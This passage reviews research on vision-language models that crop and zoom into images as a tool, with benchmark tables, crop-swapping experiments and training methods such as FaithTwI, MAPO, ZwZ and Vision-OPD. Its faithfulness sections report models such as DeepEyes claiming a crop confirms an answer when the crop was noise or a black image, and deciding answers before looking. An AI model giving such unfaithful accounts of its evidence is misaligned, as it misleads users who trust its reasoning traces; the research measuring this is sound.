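| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 (+3.6) | 74.4 (−0.4) | 64.0 (+4.2) | 29.7 (+7.6) | 54.4 (+10.0) |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 (+5.5) | 72.0 (+4.8) | 67.4 (+5.8) | 33.7 (+21.3) | 53.6 (+11.9) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 (+6.9) | 78.9 (+5.0) | 75.7 (+3.8) | 36.9 (+11.7) | 54.7 (−3.7) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 (+4.4) | 80.1 (0.0) | 76.9 (−1.6) | 38.9 (+6.8) | 50.3 (−1.3) |
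| Thyme | 80.2 (+3.0) | 74.7 (+3.6) | 68.2 (+4.8) | 43.7 (+2.6) | 48.9 (+6.3) |

DeepEyes gains nothing on any benchmark. Mini-o3 gains 21.3 points on VisualProbe, while Qwen3-VL-8B gains 6.9 on V* and loses 3.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

Some of these gains are uncertain. Mini-o3 averaged 85.1% on V* over four runs with its tool, and using that average would cut its gain there from 5.5 points to about 2.8. The large gains of Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3 on MME-RealWorld-Lite are also doubtful. Their scores with the tool, 64.4% and 65.5%, are identical to those Zhao and colleagues list for the full English MME-RealWorld, a much larger set of questions. If the two scores do come from the full benchmark, they are not directly comparable with the tool-free scores. In *Walk the Talk*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reran Mini-o3 on the Lite version and got only 49.4%, although their set-up also gave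 DeepEyes a lower score.

### Replacing every crop

In the second experiment, when the model called its tool, the program returned a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same image. The model could respond to that crop and call the tool again. Wang and colleagues decided against replaying the original rollouts with new pictures because their text already describes what the real crops showed.

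| Model | V* (change in points) | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite | Calls per V* question, real → random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | +0.5 | −0.9 | −1.6 | +1.3 | −0.1 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | −2.1 | −3.2 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −15.1 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Mini-o3 | −64.2 | −56.4 | −57.4 | −52.6 | −50.4 | 2.1 → 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −60.7 | −37.5 | −38.5 | −37.4 | −21.3 | 1.1 → 6.5 |
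| Qwen3-VL-4B | −48.2 | −20.8 | −28.7 | −36.9 | −14.7 | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Thyme | −1.0 | −0.4 | +1.1 | −0.6 | +1.0 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

Mini-o3's score on V* fell from 87.8% to 23.6% when the images its tool returned were corrupted. The scores of DeepEyes and Thyme barely changed. DeepEyes calls its tool about once per question but answers the same way whatever image comes back. Thyme makes only about one call per ten questions, so very few of its crops could be corrupted, and its result is little evidence of whether it uses them.

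The models responded differently to altered images on a V* question about what a glove is made of. DeepEyes wrote that the glove looked like rubber and that it would zoom in to confirm. The tool returned random noise, and DeepEyes wrote that the glove "is indeed made of" a material matching rubber. Mini-o3 received a random crop, detected that it had missed the glove and tried another box. Qwen3-VL-8B received a black rectangle, output an apology for a technical problem and worked out the answer from the original photo.

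Qwen3-VL-8B often recovered from black rectangles in this way, and its V* score fell by only 29.3 points with them, compared with 60.7 with random crops. Wang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking images mislead it more easily. That explanation is incomplete, because the score fell by 62.3 points with pure noise, which doesn't look like a plausible photo.

### A large drop has more than one cause

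Each rollout was limited to 12 calls, so a model that kept requesting a better crop could run out before answering, which counted as wrong. With random crops, 84.8% of Mini-o3's rollouts on V* hit the limit, as did 59.2% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 50.3% of Qwen3-VL-4B's. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the program sent the model a message at the limit saying that it had no calls left and must answer.

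| V* accuracy (%) | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crops | 87.8 | 91.1 | 86.4 |
| No tool | 82.3 | 84.2 | 82.0 |
| Random crops, forced to answer at the limit | 36.6 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Random crops, not forced | 23.6 | 30.4 | 38.2 |

The no-tool row can be used to split the drop into three parts. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 60.7 points. It recovered 42.6 of them when it had to answer, so that part reflects endless searching. Another 6.9 points come from losing the benefit the tool normally provides. The remaining 11.2 are damage from the bad crops, since the model scored that much lower with them than with no tool. For Mini-o3, the same three parts are 13.0, 5.5 and 45.7 points.

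A large drop is evidence that the model reads its crops and that bad tool output can hurt it badly. The size of the drop is a poor measure of how useful the crops are, because most of the drop comes from the model's searching and from the damage done by bad crops. Ordinary bugs, such as reading the coordinates on the wrong scale or cropping the wrong image, could have the same effect as this experiment. Such bugs don't affect DeepEyes, but only because it makes so little use of good crops.

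### Swapping a single crop

The third experiment measures how far one crop moves the model towards the right answer. Just before a call, the program inserts the marker that opens the final answer and reads off the probability the model gives to each option. The gap is

$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{strongest wrong option})$$

The program takes the same reading after the call with the real crop, and again after the same call with a random crop (averaged over three random crops). Visual Evidence Gain, or VEG, is the difference between the two improvements:

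$$\text{VEG} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{random}} - g_{\text{before}}) = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{random}}$$

Take a multiple-choice question about what kind of shop a small sign belongs to. The numbers are illustrative.

| Moment | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After the real crop | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
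| After a random crop | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Calling the tool widened the gap by 0.60 when it returned the real crop and by 0.15 when it returned a useless one, so the VEG is 0.45.

On V*, the averages over all calls were:

| Model | Change in gap, real crop | Change in gap, random crop | VEG | Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
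| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

DeepEyes is much more confident in the right answer after a tool call, but 87% of that increase also appears when the crop is irrelevant. Some of the increase may be an artefact of the method. The marker inserted before the call forces an answer when the model was about to write a tool call, which could make its initial confidence unusually low.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the value of a crop depends on when the model asks for it. In 64% of its calls, the gap already exceeded 0.95, so the crop could add almost nothing. In the other calls, VEG averaged 0.55. Crops can also mislead the model, and VEG averaged −0.20 in rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. Mini-o3 gains less from later calls, with average VEG falling from 0.104 on the first call to 0.011 from the fourth call on.

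### Four groups of rollouts

Wang and colleagues then used these readings to sort whole rollouts into four groups:

- No call: the model never used the tool.
- Calling without looking: the gap exceeded 0.95 before the first call, or no call in the rollout reached a VEG of 0.01.
- Looking without planning: at least one crop helped, but the model went on calling after its gap had passed 0.95, or it hit the call limit.
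- Calibrated: all other rollouts, in which a crop helped and the model stopped in time.

A group's contribution to the tool's overall effect is its share of rollouts times the average difference the tool made in that group. On V*, for example, calibrated rollouts were 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's total, and having the tool raised accuracy on those questions by 36.2 points, so this group contributed 7.6 points. The table gives each group's share, with its contribution in points in brackets.

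| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Calibrated | Looking without planning | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 24.1% (+3.5) | 4.2% (−0.9) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 20.9% (+7.6) | 3.1% (−0.1) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 45.0% (+3.3) | 9.9% (+0.6) | +5.5 |

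Most of the benefit comes from the calibrated group, which is a minority of rollouts in every model. Similarly, on HR-Bench 4K, 10.1% of Qwen3-VL-8B's rollouts contributed 4.4 points of its 5.0-point gain. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that the average gain can be respectable even when most tool calls do nothing.

The shares are more informative than the contributions, because the sorting rule uses the correct answer. A rollout counts as calibrated only if some crop moved the model towards the right option, so we would expect this group to gain from the tool. The rule can also misclassify rollouts with misleading crops. If a crop pushes the model firmly towards a wrong answer, its VEG is negative, which is below 0.01, so the rule can label the rollout "calling without looking" even though the model clearly looked. For Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers, the best VEG in each rollout averaged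 −0.43, so this must happen fairly often among its errors.

Independent evidence supports the "calling without looking" label, though. Across DeepEyes, Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3, the models had written their final answer before calling the tool in about 58% of the rollouts with that label, compared with about 28% of the calibrated ones.

### Text where the crop would be

One objection to all these swaps is that the model was trained with useful crops, so a bad one might disrupt its answer just because it is unfamiliar, whatever evidence it contains. Shao and colleagues avoided this by changing the training as well. In their method, TextCall, the model writes its reasoning and its crop request as usual, but a fixed text notice that the image output was skipped replaces the crop in both training and testing.

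Two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B were trained on the same 65,000 worked examples, except that one copy's examples contained crops and the other's contained the placeholder. The last column shows the average score across V*, the two HR-Bench versions, a general vision test and the two halves of CV-Bench.

| Model (accuracy, %) | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with crops | 78.5 | 69.3 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
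| Trained with the placeholder | 78.0 | 73.1 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Untrained, tool prompt | 62.8 | 54.8 | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| Untrained, answering directly | 80.6 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 73.9 |

Removing the crops did not hurt performance overall. Shao and colleagues conclude that the returned image is largely redundant and that the benefit comes from the text of the tool call, which already directs the model to a named target and region.

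The last row makes this conclusion hard to accept, because the untrained model does better answering directly than either trained model does. There was therefore no gain over direct answering to attribute to the text or the crop. Training mostly recovered the performance lost to the tool prompt. The experiment does show that crops added nothing under this training recipe, which is a useful warning. But because this model got little from its crops, we can't use the result to predict how Qwen3-VL-8B would perform without its own.

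Two ablations by Shao and colleagues support the same conclusion. In the first, which used a smaller training set, they removed the reasoning, the crop code, or both from the examples. The average over V*, HR-Bench 4K and the 2D half of CV-Bench was 73.1% with both, 66.3% with only the reasoning, 61.8% with only the code, and 71.6% with neither. If the score depended on this text, removing all of it should have lowered the score most. Shao and colleagues explain that the model trained with neither falls back on answering directly, which is probably right and again suggests that direct answering is the baseline to beat. In the second ablation, they trained Qwen3-VL-8B on examples with crop coordinates shuffled between images. The average score was 78.6%, against 78.3% with the correct coordinates, so the model isn't learning from the coordinates where to look in a given image.

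In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash answered 1,000 training questions. It got 51.2% right from the question alone, 73.5% with the image, and 73.1% when the first reasoning step and crop code from the worked example replaced the image. This result is stronger evidence for the text only if the reasoning step doesn't describe the answer, and it may, because the model that wrote it could see the image. Shao and colleagues checked the crop code for leaked answers and found almost none, but they report no such check of the reasoning.

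Returned images matter in some other systems. In *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026), a model requests a changed view of a scene from an image generator, such as a map from above or the same room with an obstacle removed. Generating ten images and keeping the one that best matched the request raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on spatial questions from 53.3% to 59.0%, with no change to the text reasoning. The original photo doesn't contain the new viewpoint, whereas a crop often shows something the model has already encoded. However, models can learn to work without a helper image. *SelfThinker* (2026) reports that removing it at test time lowered ThinkMorph-7B's accuracy on a set of visual search questions from 45.9% to 39.7%, but barely changed the accuracy of models trained with the SelfThinker method (99.0% with the image and 98.9% without).

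### What models report about their crops

In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully*, Zhao and colleagues call a model faithful if what it writes after a crop agrees with what the crop shows. A model can zoom in on the wrong place and still be faithful if it writes that the target isn't there.

They tested this on V* by replacing each model's first crop with a crop centred on the target, a random crop that missed it, or a plain black image. An automatic judge then read the model's next step. Besides DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, they tested CodeV (which was rewarded in training for cropping the correct region) and their own model, FaithTwI.

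| Model | Denies a visible target | Claims a target in a random crop | Claims a target in a black image | Correct on target and random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.1% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes and CodeV perform little better than chance because DeepEyes nearly always reports the target as visible and CodeV nearly always reports it as not visible. CodeV's failure to recognise what it had cropped is particularly informative because its training rewarded good crop placement. Four human annotators labelled a sample of the responses and agreed with the automatic judge on 95.6% of those with replaced images.

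DeepEyes stated or clearly implied an answer before its first tool call on 88.0% of V* questions, and it kept 95.2% of those answers. For example, when asked about the colour of a cart, it wrote that the cart was green, chose the option "green", and then zoomed in. Early answering doesn't explain the results for the other two models, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV, which answered early on 21.8% and 8.2% of questions respectively.

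### Training on questions that need the crop

Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to the training questions. If a model can answer a question from the whole image, it earns the reward whatever it does with the crop. As training improves the model's accuracy without the tool, it can answer more questions this way, so they reselect the questions at every training step.

A segmentation model first finds small objects, no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, in large photos. A language model writes questions about them and checks the answers, so the program knows which crop $V^+$ holds the evidence for each question $q$ about image $I$. The program then has the current model answer with and without that crop, and keeps the question only if the crop helps by at least a set margin $\delta$:

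$$\text{acc}(I, V^+, q) - \text{acc}(I, q) \geq \delta$$

About 23% of the questions passed. During training, the model sees only the image and the question and has to find the region on its own.

The selection would go wrong if the model lost the ability to answer directly, because every question would then seem to need a crop. A second reward therefore favours direct answers on easy questions. If at least six of a question's 12 rollouts are correct, and at least three of those used no tool, each correct tool-free rollout earns 0.2 on top of the 0.9 for a correct answer. The training set also includes questions whose evidence the program has blurred or covered, for which the correct response is that the image doesn't show enough to answer.

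The resulting model does benefit from its crops. FaithTwI scores 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K with the tool and 71.5% with it switched off, while a version trained and tested without a tool scores 70.6%. When the first crop missed the target, FaithTwI zoomed again 92.4% of the time, whereas DeepEyes continued as if the crop were correct in 90.9% of such cases.

Question selection contributes less to the truthful reports than the paper claims. Without selection and the second reward, the model still judged 91.9% of the crops correctly, compared with 94.5% for the full method. Without the 1,000 worked examples that preceded reinforcement learning, it judged only 51.9% correctly. In those examples, the text after each crop states whether the target is fully, partly or not visible, which is almost exactly what the test measures. Selection and the second reward together produced larger gains on other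 tests, adding 5.4 points on HR-Bench 8K and 8.7 on HaloQuest, which tests whether models invent things that aren't in the picture.

### Scoring whether the crop matches the plan

Yang and colleagues start from a different failure, in which the model writes a sensible plan and then crops the wrong part of the image. In one of their examples, a model trained with ordinary GRPO wrote that it needed to zoom in on a motorcycle, cropped an irrelevant area and gave the wrong colour for a helmet. A reward based only on the final answer does not penalize this failure when the model guesses the right answer.

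Their method, Multimodal Agentic Policy Optimization (MAPO), requires the model to attach a specific label to every crop request, such as "the man in the red shirt" instead of "person". CLIP, a small model that measures how well a text matches a picture, then compares the label with the crop and gives a score $z_t$. For a rollout with $T$ calls, the semantic score is

$$S = \frac{z_T + \lambda z_{T-1} + \lambda^{2} z_{T-2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-1} z_1}{T}$$

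with $\lambda = 0.95$. The training program normalises this score within the group of rollouts, as GRPO does with ordinary rewards, and adds it to the advantage from the final answer with a weight of 0.4.

Dividing by $T$ prevents the model from collecting more reward just by making more calls. Yang and colleagues also say that the discount allows for early mistakes, but the allowance is small. For example, a rollout that finds the target immediately and scores 0.30 receives a reward of 0.30. One that misses with 0.10 and then finds the target with 0.30 receives (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.30) / 2, or about 0.20, so it still earns less for having searched.

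On the 9-billion-parameter model Ovis2.5, MAPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points on V* (89.5% against 88.6%), 2.5 points on HR-Bench 4K and 1.6 points on HR-Bench 8K. Late in a long training run, GRPO's reward collapsed when the GRPO-trained model stopped calling its tools correctly, while MAPO's reward kept rising. The paper's proof that the semantic score makes training less noisy assumes that this score is a less noisy measure of good reasoning than the final answer is.

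MAPO improves the model's choice of where to crop, but faithfulness also requires the model to use the crop. The model writes the label before it sees the crop, so the semantic score doesn't measure whether the model uses the crop afterward. A model like CodeV could crop the right object, label it accurately, earn a high semantic score, and then answer that the object is absent. Yang and colleagues don't report a crop-swapping test, which would have settled whether their model uses its crops.

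### Whether a visible crop lets people check the answer

Zhao and colleagues argue that external zooming has the advantage of showing which region of the image an answer is based on, provided the model uses its crops faithfully. A model that answers in one look leaves no such record.

The trace often misrepresents how the model reached its answer. On about 84% of V* questions, DeepEyes had already reached its final answer before seeing any crop, so its crops explain very little. Its written comments are worse than no trace, because a user who reads that the close-up confirms the answer will trust the answer more, even if the close-up was a black image.

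But a reader can also use a crop to check the answer, whatever the model did with it. If the crop shows a bakery sign and the model answered "bakery", the answer is right. This works only if the crop contains the evidence and the reader looks at the crop itself instead of the model's description of it. Annotators found the target in 66.3% of DeepEyes's first crops and 90.9% of FaithTwI's, so about one in three of DeepEyes's first crops would give the reader nothing to check the answer against.

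This second use doesn't require an external loop. A model that answers in one look could print the coordinates of the relevant region next to its answer, and ordinary software could show the reader that part of the photo without sending it back to the model.

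## Training on zoomed images so that the model can answer from one look

Developers can also use crops during training but not when the model answers questions. A model often fails on a whole photo but succeeds on a crop of it. *Vision-OPD* (Yuan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models scored 18 to 22 points higher on questions about small details when they received the right crop instead of the full image. Developers can therefore use answers from crops to train models to answer from whole images.

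### From a crop to a training question

Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, call their method region-to-image distillation. Large models write and answer questions about small crops, and a smaller model learns to answer the same questions from the whole photo. One item they print asks which brand name is on the orange mudguard of a bicycle, with the options City Cycle, Lipton, ICE TEA and Bike Share. An item like this goes through six steps:

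1. Choose a region. Qwen3-VL-235B lists the objects in the photo, and the segmentation model SAM 3 draws a box around each. The program keeps boxes that cover less than 10% of the image, cuts them out and doubles their width and height. One crop shows part of the mudguard.
2. Write questions. Qwen3-VL-235B sees only the crop and writes three questions, including the one about the brand name.
3. Vote on the answer. Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V each answer four times from the crop. The program keeps the question only if more than six of the eight answers agree. Here the answer is ICE TEA.
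4. Tie the question to the full image. In the whole photo, the correct answer is Lipton, so the label from the crop would now be wrong. The program draws the box on the photo and adds an instruction to consider only what is inside it, which makes ICE TEA correct again.
5. Drop easy questions. Qwen3-VL-8B tries the boxed version four times, and the program discards the question if it succeeds more than twice.
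6. Train the student on the boxed photo with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each rollout earns 1 for the agreed answer and 0 otherwise.

This method produced 74,000 training questions. The student model never receives the crop, and it receives the box only during training. Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models this way and call the results ZwZ. The training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's scores from 86.4% to 91.1% on V*, from 78.9% to 84.4% on HR-Bench 4K and from 74.6% to 82.0% on HR-Bench 8K.

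### What the crops and boxes contribute

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on different versions of a 10,000-question set to see which steps matter. The last column gives the average score on six benchmarks, the three shown and three others.

| Training questions | ZoomBench | V* | HR-Bench 8K | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.9 | 86.4 | 74.6 | 64.9 |
| Written from the whole image | 41.0 | 84.8 | 78.1 | 66.9 |
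| Written from crops, no box | 46.3 | 88.5 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Written from crops, box coordinates in the question | 47.0 | 89.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| Written from crops, box drawn on the image | 52.9 | 91.6 | 81.4 | 70.9 |

Training on questions written from crops works better than training on questions written from whole images, even without a box and even though some of the crop-based labels are wrong for the whole photo. Drawing the box adds another 2.9 points. The box both makes those labels correct and shows the model where to look, and either could explain the gain. Putting coordinates in the question also makes the labels correct but adds nothing on average, which suggests that the visual cue matters, unless the model had trouble locating the coordinates in the image.

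On tests built elsewhere, Wei and colleagues' training questions improved the model only slightly more than the Thyme questions did. They trained the same model, with the same algorithm, on their own 74,000 questions and on the sets built for DeepEyes and Thyme. Over 11 benchmark scores, their questions gave an average of 68.1% and the Thyme questions 66.1%. Most of this lead comes from ZoomBench, which they built with nearly the same pipeline as their training questions. Without ZoomBench, the averages are 69.1% and 68.6%, compared with 65.4% before training. Reinforcement learning on the Thyme photo questions was therefore enough to produce most of the gain on the other tests, much as Ma and colleagues' models improved when they trained without a tool.

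### ZoomBench: the same question on the photo and on the crop

ZoomBench has 845 questions about six kinds of detail, such as the colour of a valve handle on a hydrant or the flag on the stern of a boat. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and answered draft questions from crops. Three of the researchers then checked 1,960 drafts against the crop and the full image, and kept those that were clear, correct and not too easy. The images have no boxes drawn on them, and none appear in the training data.

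Each question comes with the crop that contains the evidence, so a model can answer it once from the whole image and once from the crop. Wei and colleagues call the difference in accuracy the zooming gap. The table gives percent accuracy on the whole image and on the crop, with the gap in brackets. The number of questions of each kind can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of detail | Questions | Qwen3-VL-8B | ZwZ-8B |
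|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 204 | 29.9 → 48.0 (18.1) | 40.7 → 54.9 (14.2) |
| Text | 123 | 48.0 → 69.1 (21.1) | 67.5 → 81.3 (13.8) |
| Colour | 242 | 38.0 → 64.1 (26.0) | 68.6 → 81.4 (12.8) |
| Structure | 155 | 37.4 → 74.2 (36.8) | 58.7 → 76.1 (17.4) |
| Material | 61 | 39.3 → 63.9 (24.6) | 57.4 → 78.7 (21.3) |
| Identification | 60 | 43.3 → 68.3 (25.0) | 55.0 → 75.0 (20.0) |
| All | 845 | 37.9 → 63.1 (25.2) | 58.1 → 73.4 (15.3) |

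Training reduced the gap between accuracy on crops and accuracy on whole images by about two-fifths, from 25.2 to 15.3 points. Accuracy on whole images rose by 20 points, but accuracy on crops also rose by 10, and crops require little searching. So roughly half of the improvement on whole images seems to come from reading details better or getting used to this style of question, and the rest from finding the details in a large image.

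The remaining 15 points are a rough estimate of how much a zoom tool could still add for ZwZ-8B. An actual tool would probably add less, because the model would have to find the region itself, whereas the benchmark supplies it. The trained model answers only 55% of counting questions correctly even when given the crop.

Much larger models have a zooming gap too. Gemini 3 Flash scored 59.3% on whole images and 78.3% on crops. Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, had a gap of 16.9 points, nearly as small as ZwZ-8B's.

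### When zooming at run time is still needed

Wei and colleagues propose a rule for deciding which tools a model can do without. If a tool brings in information that the model couldn't have predicted from the image, as a web search does, the model has to call it. If the tool only makes existing evidence easier to use, training can replace it. They put cropping, flipping, rotating, denoising, object detection and depth estimation in the second category. Their experiments cover only cropping, so their claim about the other tools is a prediction, which assumes that the model has enough capacity to learn what the specialist tools do.

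They make an exception for images that have to be shrunk to fit the pixel budget, and avoided this case by encoding images at full resolution. If shrinking had made the shop sign unreadable, this kind of training could teach the student little more than to guess what shop signs usually say. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) likewise concludes that the information that survives visual encoding limits how much of a tool's ability a model can learn.

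Lucky guesses aside, a gain from one-look training therefore proves that, for the questions the model newly gets right, the evidence was already in its first view and it had failed to use it. These failures were computation-bound. A crop tool might still have helped the untrained model use that evidence. The gain also proves nothing about images that lose the evidence before the model receives them.

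### Vision-OPD: one model as teacher and student

In region-to-image distillation, the student gets feedback only on whether its final answer was right, while on-policy self-distillation corrects it at every token. The student trains on answers it generates ("on-policy"), and the teacher is a copy of the same model given extra information ("self"). In Yuan and colleagues' method, Vision-OPD, that extra information is the crop.

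The student receives the full photo with a box drawn on it and writes an answer. The teacher receives only the crop, enlarged twofold, and doesn't write anything. At each position in the student's answer, the program compares the probabilities that the two assign to the next token. If the student and the teacher give the probabilities $S_n$ and $T_n$ to the possible tokens at position $n$, and the answer has $N$ tokens, the loss is

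$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{JSD}(T_n, S_n)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two, $M_n$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(T_n, S_n) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T_n \,\|\, M_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S_n \,\|\, M_n)$$

Yuan and colleagues show a photo in which Qwen3.5-9B calls a pair of ear protectors black when given the whole image, but correctly calls them green when given the crop. Suppose the student has written "The ear protectors are" and gives "black" a probability of 0.7 and "green" 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at this token is about 0.2. It is close to zero at a word like "are", where the student and teacher give similar probabilities. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards "green". With GRPO, the model would learn nothing from this example if it answered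 "black" in every rollout.

The teacher has to change more slowly than the student. When the teacher used the student's current weights, the model's average accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. Freezing the teacher at its starting weights prevented this, and so did moving its weights 5% of the way towards the student's at each update. The two methods scored about the same.

The training set has 6,200 questions, which Qwen3.5-397B wrote from crops. Yuan and colleagues compared Vision-OPD with other ways of training Qwen3.5-9B on the same questions (accuracy in percent):

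| Training method | V* | ZoomBench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 52.1 | 84.4 | 79.1 |
| Imitating its own answers from crops | 82.2 | 58.5 | 81.9 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 85.3 | 57.5 | 86.5 | 83.1 |
| DAPO | 88.5 | 55.6 | 86.3 | 83.9 |
| Self-distillation from the correct answer | 87.4 | 57.5 | 82.3 | 79.8 |
| Vision-OPD | 94.8 | 65.8 | 86.9 | 84.6 |

The method in the row above Vision-OPD is the most useful control for the crop because it also corrects every token, but bases its corrections on the correct answer instead of the crop. Vision-OPD scores 4.6 to 8.3 points higher, so the crop provides a valuable training signal. On HR-Bench, though, ordinary reinforcement learning does nearly as well as Vision-OPD.

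The case for Vision-OPD is weaker on the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The model's score rose from 84.3% to 91.1% on V* but by less than half a point on either version of HR-Bench. Shen, He and colleagues (2026) reran the method at this size in *Describe, Don't Ask*, and scores fell from 84.4% to 80.9% on HR-Bench 4K and from 47.2% to 43.7% on TreeBench, which tests reasoning about located objects. In *Evidence-Aligned Multimodal On-Policy Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained Visual Understanding*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the 4B model with GRPO on the same data and raised its average over six benchmark scores from 69.3% to 75.5%. Yuan and colleagues reported a rise from 69.7% to 75.3% on the same six with Vision-OPD. The two teams scored answers somewhat differently, but at this size it isn't clear that the crop teacher is better than a plain reward for correct answers.

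### What the teacher's corrections contain

Hu and colleagues examined whether the teacher's corrections reflect the visual evidence. The teacher also differs from the student because it has older weights and its crop lacks the surroundings. To measure the effect of the older weights, they replaced the teacher with the current student, gave it the same crop, and checked how the corrections were spread over the words of each answer. By step 25, about a quarter of the total correction had moved to different words.

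They then covered the evidence in the full image and recorded which words this affected. The effects of covering and cropping differed by 42 to 44% on the same measure. In an example about colour, covering the evidence mainly affected the word "blue", while cropping also strongly affected "is".

Their remedy weights each correction from 0 to 1 by how closely its direction matches the change that the evidence makes to the student's prediction. Corrections in the opposite direction get zero. Only about 6% of the original training signal remains, but the resulting models outperform Vision-OPD in their tests. Most of the crop teacher's signal therefore seems unnecessary.

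Shen and colleagues argue that questions such as "What colour is the bicycle?" presuppose that the object is there, so a student trained only on them may name a colour even when there is no bicycle. The student may also come to depend on the red box, which test images don't have. Their method, CaptionOPD, replaces the questions with a fixed set of requests, such as describing the region or counting a repeated part. For general descriptions, the student first writes its text with the box visible. The program then removes the box and trains only on the text after the first sentence, because the first sentence usually names the object and so identifies what the student should look for. Over eight benchmarks, CaptionOPD averaged 71.6% with the 9B model, compared with 68.8% for Vision-OPD and 61.1% for the base model.

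### Imagine-OPD: writing down an imagined close-up

Vision-OPD doesn't prescribe how the student should reason. In *Thinking Without Images*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write as if it were zooming, although no software crops the image. When asked which side of a river a suitcase is on, the model writes that it mentally zooms into the left bank and can now see a person by a railing holding a suitcase, so the answer is "left".

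The method, Imagine-OPD, again uses one model in two roles. The student sees the photo and the question. The teacher, frozen at its starting weights, also sees crops of the annotated evidence and the correct answer. In the same notation as for Vision-OPD, the loss for one answer is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S_n \,\|\, T_n)$$

This form, called reverse KL, is large when the student assigns high probability to a word that has low probability under the teacher. In the ear-protector example it would be about 1.0, mostly because the student assigns "black" a probability of 0.7.

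Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B on 19,000 questions from the V* training set. Averaged over V*, both HR-Bench versions and MME-RealWorld-Lite, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 76.7% for the 4B model and from 72.6% to 77.1% for the 8B model. They also varied what the teacher of the 4B model could see:

| Teacher's extra information | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 80.1 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
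| Correct answer only | 82.2 | 78.5 | 73.3 |
| Annotated crops only | 87.4 | 79.8 | 75.4 |
| Crops the model chose itself, and the answer | 86.4 | 79.8 | 75.1 |
| Annotated crops and the answer | 88.0 | 83.3 | 78.6 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that the crops provide the main signal. This is clearly true on V*, where crops alone produce 7.3 of the 7.9 points gained. On HR-Bench, crops alone produce less than half of the gain and the answer alone produces almost none, so most of the improvement requires using both together.

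These comparisons don't show whether the imagined close-ups help, because the prompt supplies the phrases about mentally zooming in and every trained version in the table uses them. Testing this would require training the same model to answer without them, as Li, Chen and colleagues did for CapImagine. The phrase "I can now see" also isn't evidence that the model inspected the image again, since it has the same visual tokens before and after that sentence.

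### Beyond the Eye: predicting what the tool would return

*Beyond the Eye* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the form of a tool call but has the model generate the result. The model, BEE, can open a "tool slot" in its answer, fill it with a few tokens that represent the image a tool would have returned, such as an enlarged or rotated view, and then continue in text. The slots are optional, like ViThinker's query tokens.

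The first of two training stages uses 320,000 supervised examples. To make those with tool slots, the team ran Thyme's code tools, discarded results that didn't serve the stated purpose, and converted each remaining picture into tokens that replace the code. The other examples contain answers without slots. At first the slots barely helped because the model couldn't interpret the new tokens, so the team added exercises in describing what the tokens show.

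The second stage is reinforcement learning on 55,000 questions. The reward adds scores for a correct answer, consistent reasoning and the right format to a term that depends on how hard the question is for the current model. If $p$ is the share of correct rollouts in the group, the published formulas simplify to a single difference between using a slot and not using one:

$$R_{\text{slot}} - R_{\text{no slot}} = 0.15 + 0.3\cos(\pi p)$$

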